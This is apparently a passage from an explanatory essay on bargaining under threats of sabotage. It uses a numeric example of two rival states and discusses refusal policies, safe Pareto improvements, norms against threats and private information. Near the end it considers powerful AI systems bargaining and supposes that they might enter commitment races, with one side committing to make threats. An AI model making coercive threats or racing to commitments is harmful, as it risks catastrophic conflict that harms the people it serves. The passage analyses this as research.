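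A refusal also has to end the talks. If the trailing power could demand 32, be turned down and then accept 12, it would lose nothing by trying, so any chance of a concession would make the demand worthwhile. But a leader that refuses to reopen talks may miss a good deal if the trailing power has changed its mind for honest reasons.

This policy doesn't specify which division is fair, so each state can use it to enforce its own idea of fairness. The trailing power might sincerely believe that 68 for the leader and 32 for itself is fair, perhaps because that is the solution to Nash's variable-threat model. It could then treat the leader's demand for 88 as unfair and accept it only 61 percent of the time, which would keep the leader's expected payoff below 68. Sabotage could therefore still occur even if both states followed the policy in good faith.

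In a reply to Yudkowsky's post, one reader suggested that each side should receive what the other considers fair. The leader would get 68 and the trailing power 12. They would waste the remaining 20, but there would be no sabotage. Other readers objected that each side could then make a new kind of threat, to lower its estimate of what the other deserved, and would lose nothing by doing so. Yudkowsky's version avoids this problem because a side that exaggerates its claim ends up worse off.

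### Keeping the threats but reducing the damage

*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) looks for changes to the way two sides bargain that make both better off, whatever their original strategies were. The sides agree to make conflict less harmful but keep bargaining as though it would do as much harm as before. The agenda is about conflicts between powerful AI systems, which might be able to make commitments that others can check.

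In the running example, the two states could commit in advance to look for a less destructive outcome than sabotage if their demands clash. The leader would still demand 88, and the trailing power would still demand 32. But instead of ending with 36 for the leader and 0 for the trailing power, they might settle for at least 68 and 12, which is what each would get by accepting the other's demand in full. Research described in the agenda sets out conditions under which each side would choose such a commitment for itself.

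Both sides might accept this approach partly because it keeps the reward for threats. A trailing power that would lose 20 units under a rule against threats has no reason to oppose one that only limits the damage. But both sides might demand more once a failure to agree would do them less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects a side to take part only if doing so won't encourage the other to raise its demands. Commitment races would also remain a danger.

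### Would rival states keep to such rules?

An arbitrator could apply any of these rules if both states accepted its authority. Without one, refusing has the same problem as sabotage, which is that the state may not want to go through with it when the time comes. Once the leader believes a threat, it would rather have 68 than risk being left with 36, so a policy of refusing works only if something binds the leader to it. Few governments would let a random number decide whether they suffer a devastating attack, but requiring a divided legislature to approve any deal could have a similar effect, because the outcome of the vote is uncertain. A leader that faces several potential spoilers also has more reason to refuse, since a concession to one might encourage the others.

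Refusing to reward threats makes sense only against a state that can be deterred. If the trailing power would attack anyway because it expects to be dominated, refusing brings on the attack without deterring anything. The leader would have to tell a frightened state from an opportunistic one that exaggerates its fears.

States could instead develop a norm against threats. Anbarci and colleagues think diplomats' complaints about threats may help maintain such norms, even though they can sound hypocritical coming from armed states. Japan's constitution renounces the threat or use of force to settle international disputes. Japan has armed forces, but some of its people still resist building a military to match its economy.

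Whether a norm would last depends on what each side gains by breaking it. Suppose the leader can also threaten retaliation, as in the earlier example. A norm that binds both sides gives the trailing power 12. If it breaks the norm while the leader keeps to it, it gets 32 minus the cost of its weapon. If the leader answers with its own threat, the trailing power gets 22 minus that cost. The trailing power therefore gains by breaking the norm if its weapon costs less than 20 when the leader doesn't respond, or less than 10 when the leader does.

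With the earlier cost of 8, the trailing power would break the norm either way. It would end with 14 even after the leader responded, so the leader could try to save the norm by offering slightly more than 14. The leader would then keep nearly 86, which is better than the 78 it would get if both sides made threats. But the norm would no longer prevent threats from influencing the outcome, because the size of the payment would depend on what the trailing power could get by making one.

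For weapons that cost between 10 and 20, the norm survives only if the leader notices a breach in time to respond. Wolitzky (2022), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, shows that detection alone may not be enough. In his model, one side claims resources and the other sees the claim only imperfectly before deciding whether to contest it. If they play repeatedly, the prospect of later conflict can deter aggressive claims when the claimant knows what the other side saw, but deterrence may be impossible when that information stays private. Secret intelligence about a sabotage programme is private in this way, and publishing it might reveal the leader's sources, so inspections whose results both sides see would help more.

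Secrecy can also weaken the reward for a strong fallback. When everyone knows both fallbacks, improving a side's fallback never gets it a worse deal under standard bargaining rules. But *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) finds that if a side's fallback is private, the deal may not depend on it. A state with a poor fallback could claim to have a good one, so its rival has little reason to offer more in response. Secrecy gives less protection against sabotage, because sabotage lowers the leader's fallback, and the leader may know how vulnerable it is even if the trailing power doesn't.

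The two states would also have to agree on a rule. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) considers bargainers who can't communicate and have to guess which rule others will choose. It favours Nash's product rule over Kalai–Smorodinsky, partly because more models of negotiation lead to it and because many bargainers would probably think of it first. But even if both states chose Nash's rule, they could disagree about whether to start from 80 and 4 or from 36 and 0, and the whole value of the sabotage capacity depends on that choice.

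Anthony DiGiovanni raises the same difficulty for advanced AI systems in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but sees no strong reason to expect them to arrive at compatible ideas of fairness. Each side also has a reason to make its decisions depend less on the other's. The result could be another commitment race, in which the leader commits to refusing threats and the trailing power commits to making them.
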